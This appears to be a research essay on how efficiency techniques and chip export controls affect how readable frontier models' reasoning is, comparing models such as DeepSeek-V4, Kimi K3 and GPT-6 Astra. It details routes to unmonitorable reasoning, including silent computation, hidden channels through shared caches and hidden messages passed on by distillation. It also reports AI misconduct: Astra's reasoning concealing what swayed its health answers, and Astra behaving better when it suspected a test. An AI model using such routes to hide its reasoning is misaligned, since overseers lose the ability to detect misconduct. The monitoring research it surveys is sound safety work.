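The more an ordinary transformer can work out inside its forward passes, the more written steps a length penalty can remove without hurting accuracy.

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues (June 2026), measured this ability in 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026). The 43 benchmarks covered mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, software tool use and reasoning about scheming. The researchers used prompts and limits on the output format to keep the models from writing any reasoning before they answered. For each model, they plotted its success rate against the time people need for each question and found the time at which the model succeeds on half the questions.

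For GPT-5.5, that time horizon is about three minutes. Across the models, it has doubled every 373 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. The researchers also measured difficulty by the fewest tokens that o3-mini, an older OpenAI reasoning model, needed to solve each question. Without writing out any reasoning, GPT-5.5 can solve questions for which o3-mini needed about 1,500 tokens.

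Some of these figures are uncertain because Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the human times for many of the benchmarks, and because questions that test factual recall measure memory as well as reasoning. But forcing a reasoning model to answer immediately may make it perform worse than it could, so Ward and colleagues treat their results as a lower bound. They also stress that they measured how much a model could reason unseen, not how much it does.

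Three minutes of human thought may be enough to notice that a request looks like a test or to decide whether to obey an instruction, but probably not to plan a long campaign of deception. If the trend continues, the horizon will reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

The amount that models can do has grown faster with written reasoning than without it. An earlier study of software tasks found that the amount they can do with written reasoning doubled every 182 days, a 16-fold increase in two years, compared with about fourfold without it. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but it suggests that models have come to depend more on written reasoning for the hardest work they can do, even though they can also do more without it.

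### Why better pretraining matters

The November 2026 study by Pachocki and colleagues helps explain this growth because it linked better pretraining to more unwritten reasoning. They judged pretraining by the base model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Some changes to the architecture also improved reasoning without a chain of thought. In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected further evidence for a strong correlation between perplexity and unwritten reasoning, and urged all leading laboratories to publish the relationship for their own models.

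A correlation of this kind could partly reflect other things that improve at the same time, such as the choice of training data. OpenAI's 2025 study is closer to a controlled experiment. Its researchers trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100, gave them all reinforcement learning on the same tasks, and compared them at equal capability. A smaller model that thought for longer could often match a larger one that thought briefly, and was easier to monitor. It needed more compute per answer, and the researchers call this extra compute a "monitorability tax". They trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the pattern well.

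Models may also differ in how well they can control what their reasoning reveals. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that this control was weak overall, somewhat stronger in larger models, and weaker when models thought for longer or had more post-training. The November study found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can strengthen it, which partly conflicts with the March result on post-training. If model-generated data has this effect, distillation from American models might also make a Chinese model's chain of thought less trustworthy.

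### Short of serving chips or short of training chips?

A developer that is short of serving compute has reason to raise the length penalty, which makes oversight harder. A shortage of training compute makes oversight easier, because it leads to a smaller or less thoroughly pretrained base model that has to write down more of its reasoning.

The evidence for the pretraining effect is better than the evidence on length penalties. The pretraining effect appears in models released over seven years and in OpenAI's controlled comparison, and the structure of a transformer gives a reason to expect it. The experiments on length penalties test cause and effect more directly, but their results conflict even on the direction of the effect, and most of them used small models and artificial cues. A model that has to write down its reasoning still may not reveal misconduct. *Chain of Thought Monitoring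 Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) demonstrated monitoring failures on tasks that the models could not do without written reasoning.

The benefit for oversight may also be modest. Suppose the controls leave a Chinese laboratory's base models six months behind. At the measured trend, its best model could do tasks that take a person about 2.1 minutes, instead of 3, without writing out its reasoning. The confidence interval for the doubling time gives a range of 1.4 to 2.5 minutes. Some of the actual lag comes from a lack of money or experience, so the controls' effect would be smaller still.

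While Chinese developers could buy the H20, conditions therefore favoured modest base models that reasoned at length. The later limits on memory favour shorter reasoning. A developer short of both kinds of compute would want to shorten its model's reasoning, but because its base model is weaker, it would lose accuracy sooner than a rival with more compute that made the same cut.

More efficient pretraining could remove even that difference. The base model of the smaller V4.1-Flash predicts DeepSeek's internal documents and code better than V4-Pro's base model. If better prediction leads to more silent reasoning regardless of how a developer achieves it, a lab that learns to pretrain well on few chips will also end up with models that can reason more without writing it down.

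## Do sparse, compressed and low-precision models become harder to inspect?

DeepSeek and Moonshot AI save much of their compute by using mixtures of experts, more efficient attention, smaller caches and numbers with fewer bits. These techniques leave the chain of thought in ordinary text, but they change what happens inside the model. They could make its internal states harder to decode, or let it do more reasoning between one word and the next. They also affect how many outside researchers can run a published model.

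### Mixture of experts

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, and developers usually enlarge it partly by adding layers. They can enlarge a mixture-of-experts model by adding experts side by side, which doesn't lengthen any chain of computation. A mixture-of-experts model should therefore have a lower opaque serial depth (the longest chain of computation without a readable step) than a dense model of the same size.

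Brown-Cohen and colleagues tried this with an automatic calculator. They specified a model with 28 layers and 64 experts per layer that uses 11.4 billion of its 91 billion parameters for each token. Its depth came to 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, a dense Google model that uses about as many parameters per token. (A more careful calculation by hand gives 8,754 for Gemma.)

Roughly two-thirds of this gap comes from the number of layers, which depends on the particular design. Gemma 3 12B has 48 layers, and with only 28 its depth would be about 6,600. Real mixtures of experts can also have many layers, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro with 61 and Kimi K3 with 93.

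Still, the general pattern supports the finding. Among open models, Sheffield and colleagues found that depth grows roughly as the number of parameters used per token raised to the power 0.26. On that trend, a dense model with V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters would be about 2.5 times as deep as one that uses 49 billion per token. The real benefit of sparsity is smaller, because a dense model could match V4-Pro's performance with far fewer than 1.6 trillion parameters.

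Experts might also be easier to decode. A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes its activity hard to interpret. If the router, which assigns tokens to experts, sends an expert only certain kinds of token, that expert's neurons may have fewer things to represent.

*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) trained simple classifiers on 12 models to detect each of 58 concepts, such as a part of speech or a type of code, from a few neurons. Classifiers that used only one neuron often did nearly as well as those that used many in mixture-of-experts models, but did much worse in dense models. The mixture-of-experts models' advantage was larger when they used a smaller share of their experts for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an Alibaba model that uses 8 of its 128 experts, did better than Mixtral-8x7B, which uses 2 of 8. K3 uses 16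 of 896, so if the trend continues, its neurons should be comparatively easy to interpret.

The test somewhat favored mixtures of experts. The classifier for an expert only had to sort the tokens that the router had sent there, so the router had already done some of the sorting. The researchers also picked the best result from any expert in any layer, and a mixture of experts usually has more neurons to pick from. But OLMoE-1B-7B also beat OLMo-7B, a dense model with about as many total parameters, so the number of neurons can't explain the whole advantage.

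### What does an expert do?

Researchers disagree more about whole experts than about single neurons. Herbst and colleagues had one language model write a one-sentence description of each of hundreds of experts, and a second model use the description to predict which texts would activate the expert. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 out of 1. One expert closes brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX, and another responds to the administrative geography of Iran.

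Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, came to a similar view with a more exact method. They work mainly at ByteDance, itself a constrained developer, and studied three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. For each layer they trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a vector as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. Ideally, each feature stands for one idea. Because the layer's output is a weighted sum of its experts' outputs, the strength of feature i splits exactly into the contribution of each expert j:

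f_i = Σ_j g_j · (w_i · u_j) + b_i

Here g_j is the weight the router gives expert j, u_j is that expert's output, w_i is the direction the autoencoder uses to detect the feature, and b_i is a constant. Suppose the router gives one expert a weight of 0.2 and another 0.3, and their outputs match the direction with strengths of 5 and 0.5. Multiplying each weight by its strength gives contributions of 1.0 and 0.15, so the first expert contributes much more to the feature despite its lower weight.

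In the 30th layer, the top contributing expert supplied an average of 51% of an active feature's total, although the largest router weight averaged only 23%. Across the three layers, one or two experts dominated 85% to 93% of the features. Many experts had recognisable subjects, such as Java or front-end web code.

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) reached a less encouraging conclusion from studying OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE-1B-7B. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted whether the router would choose it. They also grouped all the features by meaning into about 50 clusters. If each expert had one subject, its 20 features would fall into one cluster, but they fell into about 11 on average, compared with 17 if the assignment were random. Written explanations that listed several subjects per expert predicted routing with a score of 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b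 and 0.60 for OLMoE.

Two things may explain why a single expert in a mixture-of-experts model handles several subjects. Subjects that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering with each other. Developers also train the router to spread tokens evenly across experts, which can force tokens on the same subject into different experts when a training batch covers few subjects.

The two results are partly compatible. Zhuo and colleagues studied what experts contribute to a layer's output, while Lasy and colleagues studied why the router selects them. An overseer may be able to tell what an expert just did without being able to explain why the router selected it.

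Routing records might also help a monitor directly, since a developer can collect them with almost no extra computation. *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) reports that the pattern of chosen experts carries information about the type of task, though it tested only one model on a small set of prompts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) give reasons for doubt in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*. In their five models, the experts used on a prompt didn't predict those used while writing the answer. Deep layers used nearly the same experts for unrelated inputs, especially in reasoning models, which an overseer would most want to monitor. These studies looked for topics and tasks, and detecting sabotage is much harder than recognizing a topic such as Java.

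Mixtures of experts are harder for outside researchers to study because a computer has to hold all the experts in memory, even though each token uses only a few. At 4 bits per parameter, K3's weights take about 1.4 terabytes, which fills 18 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. A dense model with 104 billion parameters, the number K3 uses per token, would fit on one. Herbst and colleagues had to leave DeepSeek-V3 out of their study because they lacked the memory and compute. A university group may therefore be free to download these models but lack the hardware to study them.

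### Why Kimi K3 is "somewhat concerning"

K3's linear attention might allow hidden reasoning. In 69 of K3's layers, each token updates a matrix, so information can pass through many successive updates without ever appearing as a word. If each update had to wait for the one before, a million-token text would allow a million consecutive hidden steps in a single layer.

The updates are simpler than that. A token's key, value and fading rate come from the layer below, so they don't depend on the matrix itself. Each update therefore has the form

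S_new = M · S_old + N

where the layer can work out M and N in advance. Two updates in a row combine into one of the same form, with M₂M₁ in place of M and M₂N₁ + N₂ in place of N. A computer can combine the updates in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A million updates then take 20 rounds of matrix multiplication instead of a million steps.

Each of those multiplications takes about 8 rounds of basic operations if the matrices have 128 rows, a common size. That adds about 160 rounds per layer, while an entire layer of the small Gemma3-1B takes fewer than 80. Over K3's 69 layers, the added rounds total about 11,000. This rough estimate is below the ceiling of 17,000 that Sheffield and colleagues found for open reasoning models.

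Sheffield and colleagues consider K3 "somewhat concerning", though probably less so than a model that reached the same depth by stacking ordinary layers. That seems right, because a long series of these updates can do only a limited kind of computation, and K3 still needs written tokens to carry results from its top layer back to its bottom layer.

Linear attention could also make it harder to trace where a piece of information came from. An ordinary attention layer assigns a weight to each earlier token, so an investigator can look up which tokens mattered, but K3's linear attention blends the tokens together in a matrix. V4's sparse attention might make tracing easier, because the developer could record which 1,024 entries each sparse layer picks, although each entry stands for several tokens. Both points are inferred from the models' designs rather than measured.

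### Why DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score is too high

DeepSeek-V4-Pro also has an unusually high depth score, but Sheffield and colleagues attribute this one to a problem with their measure. An ordinary transformer carries one vector per token from layer to layer, while V4 carries four and mixes them with a 4-by-4 table of weights. *DeepSeek-V4* explains that unconstrained mixing often made training unstable when many layers were stacked, so the model adjusts the table until every row and column sums to 1.

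It does this by dividing each column by its sum, then each row by its sum, and repeating both steps 20 times. A smaller table with rows (3, 1) and (1, 1) becomes (0.60, 0.40) and (0.33, 0.67) after one round, and settles near (0.63, 0.37) and (0.37, 0.63).

Each repetition has to wait for the previous one, so the 20 together add about 100 to the depth. V4-Pro does this twice in each of its 61 layers:

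100 × 2 × 61 = 12,200

This makes up most of the model's score. But the step works on only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so a model cannot plan anything within it.

The correction is smaller than 12,200, however, because the adjustment runs alongside the layer's main work, and removing it shortens the longest path by only 25%. V4-Pro's score is between 12,200 and 17,000, so the corrected score must be between about 9,200 and 12,800. The formula for an ordinary transformer gives only about 5,400 for 61 layers, a million tokens and vectors as long as V3's.

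Sparse attention may explain some of that remaining excess. To pick its 1,024 entries, a layer has to rank about 250,000 scores, which takes a standard parallel sorting method around 170 rounds. Across half of the model's layers, this would add about 5,000 rounds. Sorting scores is not the kind of hidden reasoning that worries safety researchers.

Raw depth scores would therefore make DeepSeek's model look harder to oversee than it is. Sheffield and colleagues suggest a better measure might weight each path by how much arithmetic it involves. V4-Pro's 20 repetitions would then add almost nothing to its score, but K3's much larger updates would still raise its score.

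### Smaller caches and hidden channels

Whether a smaller KV cache affects hidden reasoning depends on which layers can read the cache. DeepSeek-V3's latent attention shrinks what each layer stores without creating new connections between layers. V4.1-Flash's layers share cache entries only with layers above them, so information still moves only from lower layers to higher ones.

A different kind of sharing would remove that limit. *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability* (MBaert, 2026) considers a looped transformer that runs 10 loops per token but saves memory by keeping only five cache slots. The sixth loop then overwrites the first loop's slot. When the model starts on the next token, its first loop reads what the sixth loop computed for the previous token.

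Hidden results can now pass from a late loop to an early one at every token. Over 1,000 tokens, the longest chain of hidden computation grows from 10 loops to roughly 5,000. The model still has to write tokens to lengthen the chain, but those tokens could be filler. This memory saving would make the model's reasoning about as hard to inspect as reasoning in vectors would.

MBaert suspected that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra might work this way, and tested several OpenAI models on long series of simple calculations without letting them write out any steps. Astra handled about four times as many steps as the next-best model. It sometimes used statistical tricks to predict the result, but it was still ahead by about a factor of three on versions designed to prevent this. The tests show that Astra can do more unwritten calculation, but they don't show how. OpenAI's statement that Astra's depth is within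 a factor of two of GPT-4's would be hard to reconcile with cache sharing of this kind, unless the company counted depth separately for each token.

KV caches could also carry unreadable messages between agents, and Redwood Research wants companies to disclose whether an agent receives parts of other agents' caches. Compression makes this practice easier by reducing the amount of data to send, which may matter more than its effects within a single model. The cache for 10,000 tokens would take about 700 megabytes in V3's format, but about 9 megabytes in V4.1-Flash's long-range format.

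Developers can also save tokens by turning text into images. DeepSeek released a model in October 2025 that reads a page of text as an image and represents it with about a tenth as many tokens. If a developer uses this only to shorten what a model reads, an overseer can still inspect the original page. The model may misread a word, but its reasoning remains as visible as before.

The concern is greater if the model uses images for its own reasoning or memory. Sheffield and colleagues would still count these images as readable if they kept the meaning such images have for people. But if training adjusted the images to be useful to the next step, they could come to hold arbitrary information unrelated to what they look like. This too is an argument from design, and it does not show how readable such images would be in practice.

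### Do inspection tools survive fewer bits?

Quantization can make inspection unreliable when a developer inspects one version of a model and serves another. Tools built for a 16-bit model may give wrong results on a version with fewer bits, even if both versions give similar answers.

Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, tested this on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. Duan took a sparse autoencoder made for the 16-bit version and applied it to versions whose weights had been rounded to fewer bits. A feature "survived" if its activity on the same text had a correlation above 0.9 with its activity in the original:

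| Bits per weight | Features that survived | Change in perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.1% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 81.3% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 51.3% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 27.7% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 12.4% | +46.1% |

At 7 bits, the model predicted text better than the original by this measure, but nearly a fifth of its features no longer matched the original's. A developer who checked only the quality of the output would have missed this. At 6 bits, most of the lost features were blurred rather than unrecognisable. Of the features in the top quarter by peak activity, 92% survived, compared with 5% in the bottom quarter. If a model represents that it is being tested only through weakly active features, a tool could lose that signal early as precision falls.

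The 4-bit figure is a poor guide to DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models. Duan rounded each weight to the nearest available value, which damaged the model so badly that hardly anyone would deploy it. Developers usually choose the rounded values more carefully. DeepSeek and Moonshot also let their models adjust to 4-bit weights during training, and V4 uses 4-bit weights only for its experts. Because both companies publish the low-precision version, researchers can build their tools for the model people use. The mismatch is more likely when someone else compresses a published model further.

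Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, found no drastic change in several models quantized to 4 and 8 bits. For example, the number of inactive neurons stayed about the same. This doesn't contradict Duan, because a neuron can remain active while the features that a tool reads from it shift. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) describes the use of interpretability tools on quantized models as still preliminary.

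Lower precision also helps outsiders, because they need fewer chips to run the model. At 16 bits per weight, K3 would take up 5.6 terabytes and need 70 H100s, four times as many as at 4 bits. For a laboratory with few chips, an imperfectly matched tool for a model it can run may be more useful than a perfect tool for one that is too large.

### Does safe behaviour survive?

Quantization may make a model's safety training less effective, even if researchers can still inspect the model. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) found that converting a model to 4-bit integers made it deceive more often on one benchmark and fulfill unsafe requests more often on another. The model could still follow instructions coherently, so the change was not just a general breakdown.

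The direction of the change differs between models. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) compared 16-bit and 4-bit versions of three small chat models. These are the changes in how often they refused harmless requests, in percentage points:

| Model | Plain harmless requests | Harmless requests written like attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −6.4 | −1.0 |
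| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.4 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | +1.2 | −8.6 |

The 4-bit Llama model also complied with fewer real attacks, but it refused more harmless requests that resembled attacks. It seems to have become more likely to refuse requests written in a certain style, so the lower compliance may not mean it is safer. The change for Qwen2.5-3B on plain requests is not statistically significant. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites earlier work in which compression also had mixed effects, usually weakening safety but sometimes strengthening refusal. It proposes a way to check whether a model still detects danger internally after conversion.

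These results come from models with at most a few billion parameters that were converted after training. They are a good reason for a developer to repeat its safety tests on the version it serves. But they don't suggest that a model will be less safe if its developer switches to 4-bit weights earlier in training and does the safety training in that form.

### Removing weights

Pruning saves compute or memory by removing weights that seem to matter little. Like rounding, it damages inspection tools. Duan set the smallest 16% of Gemma-2-2B's weights to zero, which affected output quality about as much as rounding to 6 bits. Only 38.6% of the features survived, compared with 51.3% after rounding. The two methods mostly damaged the same features, so weak features seem to be vulnerable to compression in general.

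Duan's method removes the smallest weights. An earlier study that Duan cites found that Wanda, a more selective pruning method, preserves features better, and that a feature's survival doesn't reliably show whether the model depends on it. As with quantization, researchers can fit a new autoencoder to the pruned model, but this requires another training run.

### What a student model inherits

In distillation, a student model can learn its teacher's habits of reasoning as well as its skills. Whether distillation helps or hurts oversight therefore depends on how clearly the teacher writes.

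DeepSeek used distillation within its own training of V4. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, it first trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding and agent work, using reinforcement learning. It then trained a single student to imitate them. The student writes its own attempts, and training reduces the gap between its probabilities and the teacher's at each token:

gap = Σ_x p_S(x) · log[p_S(x)/p_T(x)]

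Here p_S(x) is the student's probability for token x and p_T(x) is the teacher's. Suppose the teacher is a mathematics specialist that uses an odd abbreviation 90% of the time where a person would use a plain word. A student that uses the plain word 90% of the time has a gap of 1.76. The gap falls to zero only when the student uses the abbreviation as often as its teacher. The formula doesn't distinguish a useful method from an unreadable habit, so the developer would have to catch the habit in the specialist.

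A teacher model can also pass traits to a student through text that seems unrelated to those traits. In experiments published in 2025, a student model acquired its teacher's preference for owls by training on lists of numbers the teacher had generated. The effect appeared when both models had started from the same base model, as specialist and student models within one company often do. It was much weaker between different base models, so it is less of a concern when a Chinese developer trains on an American model's output.

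Sheffield and colleagues raise the more serious possibility that a teacher model able to reason at length in hidden states could learn to hide messages in innocent-looking text. An ordinary student model might then learn to do the same by imitating the teacher, although it could never have discovered the skill alone. Their depth measure wouldn't detect this, because the student's architecture stays the same. They recommend that companies disclose when they distil from models with high opaque depth.

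A less dramatic version of this seems more likely. If a teacher leaves steps out of its chain of thought because it can do them silently, the student learns to leave them out too. A weaker student may be unable to do those steps silently, in which case its written reasoning no longer explains its answers. This is an inference from how imitation works, and the experiments with owls and numbers don't test it.

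### Sorting the techniques

In this table, "open" means the argument is based on a technique's design, not on a measurement of how well people can oversee the resulting models.

| Technique | Effect on oversight | Main ground |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Mildly helpful | Less depth for its size and clearer neurons, but outsiders need far more memory |
| 8-bit weights | Neutral | 99% of features survived in Gemma-2-2B |
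| Latent attention, upward cache sharing | Probably neutral, open | No new path from the top layer to the bottom |
| Compressed sparse attention | Probably neutral, open | The extra depth probably comes mostly from simple operations |
| Linear attention in K3 | Mildly harmful, open | More hidden depth, and sources are harder to trace |
| 4-bit conversion after training | Harmful if nobody repeats the tests | Features and refusals shift, sometimes unpredictably |
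| 4-bit weights during training | Open | Researchers can fit their tools to the published version |
| Pruning | Harmful to existing tools | Only 39% of features survived in Gemma-2-2B |
| Cache sharing between loops | Harmful, open | Hidden reasoning can grow with the length of the text |
| Passing caches between agents | Harmful, open | Monitors can't read the messages |
| Reading text as images | Open | The original text stays readable, but images used for reasoning might not |
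| Distillation | Depends on the teacher, open | The student copies clear and unclear habits alike |

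## Which developers have moved furthest from readable reasoning?

American companies have developed more of the best-known methods for reasoning in hidden states than Chinese groups have, and the best-documented fall in monitorability is in an OpenAI model. So far, the evidence is mostly against the idea that chip shortages push developers toward opaque methods. If they did, Chinese laboratories should have invented more of these methods than American ones, or adopted them sooner in their leading models.

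### Where the research came from

These are ten of the better-known methods and models, with the institutions mainly responsible for them:

| Method or model | Year | Main institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Universal Transformer, an early looped model | 2018 | Google |
| Coconut | 2024 | Meta, with UC San Diego |
| Looped model with 3.5 billion parameters | 2025 | University of Maryland, with researchers in Tübingen |
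| CODI | 2025 | King's College London |
| SIM-CoT | 2025 | Fudan University, Shanghai AI Laboratory |
| Ouro, a family of looped models | 2025 | ByteDance, with North American universities |
| Abstract chain of thought | 2026 | IBM |
| DiffusionGemma | 2026 | Google DeepMind |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B, a looped model | 2026 | Boss Zhipin, a Chinese recruitment company |
| Full-bandwidth transformer | 2026 | Apparently Microsoft |

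Three of the ten entries come mainly from China, and five of the rest come from American companies. The earliest Chinese entry, SIM-CoT, appeared nine months after Coconut and builds on it. SIM-CoT also adds a decoder that is meant to turn the hidden steps back into words, so it is an unusual example of a move away from readable reasoning.

This list is not a complete count. American companies publicise their work well in English, so their methods are more likely to become well known. A proper count would also have to adjust for how much AI research each country produces. If Chinese groups wrote 40% of all papers on language models and 40% of those on latent reasoning, they would show no special interest in latent reasoning.

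The two looped Chinese models are the best evidence for the claim. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, explains that Nanbeige4.2-3B runs its 22 layers twice for each token. ByteDance's largest Ouro model runs 48 layers four times. An ordinary layer adds roughly 80 rounds to a model's opaque serial depth, so the Nanbeige model has a depth of about 3,500 and the Ouro model about 15,000. The Nanbeige model's depth is lower than that of an ordinary transformer with 61 layers. The Ouro model has only 2.6 billion parameters, but its depth is close to 17,000, the ceiling for open models that reason in text.

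Neither model is a flagship, and both still write their reasoning as text. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) gives a fixed parameter budget as the reason for looping, which saved parameters but not computation. Its designers wanted a small model to reason better, as might any company that wants to run models on cheap hardware.

Nanbeige's researchers also tried to save memory by having both passes share one KV cache. Sharing can open a hidden channel from one token to the next, depending on which pass reads which entries. Raschka reports that sharing halved the cache but made the model perform worse, and that the researchers released the version with separate caches. Because of the drop in quality, this Chinese laboratory turned down a memory-saving method that might have harmed oversight.

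### What the leading models do

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3, the GLM models from the Chinese company Z.ai, and Alibaba's open Qwen models all reason in text. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes a model that generates text one token at a time and whose post-training "introduces no algorithmic innovation". DeepSeek innovated in the cache and the attention layers instead.

DeepSeek has also used written reasoning to make up for weaker models. *DeepSeek-V4* credits "the expansion of reasoning tokens" for V4-Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on standard reasoning tests. The smaller V4-Flash, which uses 13 billion parameters per token instead of 49 billion, gets comparable results on reasoning tasks when allowed to reason for longer. Although DeepSeek is short of chips and penalises length in training, it is spending compute on more readable text, which is close to the opposite of what the claim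 about export controls predicts.

The models compare as follows. The figure for V4-Pro leaves out the many tiny steps that inflate its raw score.

| Model | Do US controls limit the developer's chips? | Opaque serial depth | Who can read the raw reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Yes | About 9,200–12,800 | Anyone who runs the model |
| Kimi K3 | Yes | At most 17,000 | Anyone who runs the model |
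| GPT-6 Astra | No | Within a factor of two of GPT-4's | OpenAI and evaluators it admits |

The last column depends on whether a model's weights are open. Anyone who runs an open model can see every token it writes, whatever the developer's app shows. OpenAI has hidden most of the raw reasoning from users since o1, its first reasoning model, and outside testers need its permission to read it. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, could read Astra's chain of thought for two days of a three-day evaluation, but could not read that of Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

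American developers have a commercial reason for this secrecy. Kahn (2026), in the Fortune article *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model ...*, notes that obscuring part of the reasoning makes a model harder to distil, and that American companies accuse Chinese ones of copying their models this way. A comparison based on public access therefore favours the Chinese models for reasons unrelated to chips, and it doesn't show whether OpenAI's own staff can follow Astra's reasoning.

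### How much harder is Astra to monitor?

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra shows a "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability". In OpenAI's tests, a second model answers a question about what Astra did during a task, such as whether a hint changed Astra's answer. The second model sees only the chain of thought, only the actions and outputs, or both.

Averaged over the tests, monitors that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol for most reasoning lengths. Monitors that saw only actions and outputs did better on Astra, partly because its final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. That gain didn't make up for the loss in the reasoning, and monitors that saw everything still did worse on Astra.

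Most of the loss comes from Astra writing shorter chains of thought, which leave out evidence that a monitor needs and are more often empty or nearly so. When OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length, the gap largely closed in three of the test environments but remained in two others. In one of these two, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers to health questions, but its written reasoning gave what looked like an independent argument.

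Astra can also control its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. OpenAI told the models to follow arbitrary rules in their chain of thought, such as using only lowercase letters. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the rules 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 16.1%, and the older GPT-5.5 only 1.7%. A model that can shape its reasoning on request might also shape it to hide something, which makes the text less reliable for monitoring.

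The drop has limits. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning needed for a hard task in unrelated text, which suggests that the main danger lies in tasks it can do with little reasoning. Astra also seems to misbehave less. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged 34 of its runs for serious misconduct, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test in 9.6% of runs, up from 2.8%, so it may have behaved better partly because it suspected it was being tested. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model mentioned this possibility, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol.

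### Is the architecture to blame?

OpenAI hasn't confirmed that Astra loops its layers. The press report that started the debate relies on one unnamed person with knowledge of the model's development, according to flyingpenguin's blog post *OpenAI Astra “Secret Technique” Actually a Decade Old*. Raschka thinks looping is highly likely, but notes that OpenAI could instead have used up to twice as many ordinary layers.

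Jakub Pachocki said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth, so the possible range is wide. A widely repeated but unconfirmed figure is that GPT-4 has 120 layers. At 80 to 90 rounds per layer, GPT-4's depth would be roughly 10,000 and Astra's at most about 20,000. Astra would then be at the top of the range for open Chinese models or slightly above it. Redwood Research would be surprised if any closed model were more than twice as deep as the deepest open models. By this measure, there is no large gap between American and Chinese models in either direction, although OpenAI may have counted depth differently.

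OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't explain the rise in Astra's control over its chain of thought. That statement doesn't address Astra's ability to solve problems without writing out its reasoning, which OpenAI found rose along with its control. Pachocki and colleagues later reported that some architectural changes improve unwritten reasoning. Redwood Research says the cause of Astra's lower monitorability is unclear and considers the public evidence consistent with greater depth being a significant factor.

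Raschka offers a more innocent explanation, which is that a better model writes less because it makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, uses 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol for similar performance, and few people would conclude from this that Sol is dangerously opaque. Raschka's explanation probably accounts for some of the shortening. But the evidence is still missing, and the explanation can't easily account for the cases where Astra remained harder to monitor at equal length.

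Whichever of these explanations is right, American restrictions on China's chips almost certainly didn't make Astra harder to monitor. Nvidia's chief executive said that OpenAI was training Astra on about 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips, a generation the controls kept from Chinese buyers. By comparison, DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s.

A wish to save compute may have motivated Astra's use of looping, though. Kahn cites studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Raschka describes a stricter comparison that held the compute per token, the number of parameters and the cache roughly equal. In that comparison, looping reduced the training compute needed for a given quality by about 7% to 18%. Even a saving of that size would appeal to a company that spends heavily on chips and whose customers complain about prices. Astra therefore gives some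 support to the link between saving compute and losing readability, but it weakens the idea that only developers under an embargo feel pressure to save compute.

### The British findings

UK AISI's pre-release tests, published in December 2026, found monitorability weakening in other leading models as well as Astra, in some respects "faster than we anticipated" (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

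The clearest change is in unwritten reasoning. Without any written working, Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The best earlier model that the institute tested managed problems of about 6 minutes. This increase is 2.7 doublings, which would have taken 2.8 years at the 373-day doubling time that Ward and colleagues measured across many kinds of task.

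A new architecture could explain such a jump, but so could a large improvement in pretraining, and mathematics may have improved more than other skills. The two studies also timed different people on different problems, so the 2.8 years only roughly indicates how unusual the jump was.

The institute also asked models to leave certain content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The models were explicitly instructed to do this, so the results don't measure how often they do such things unprompted.

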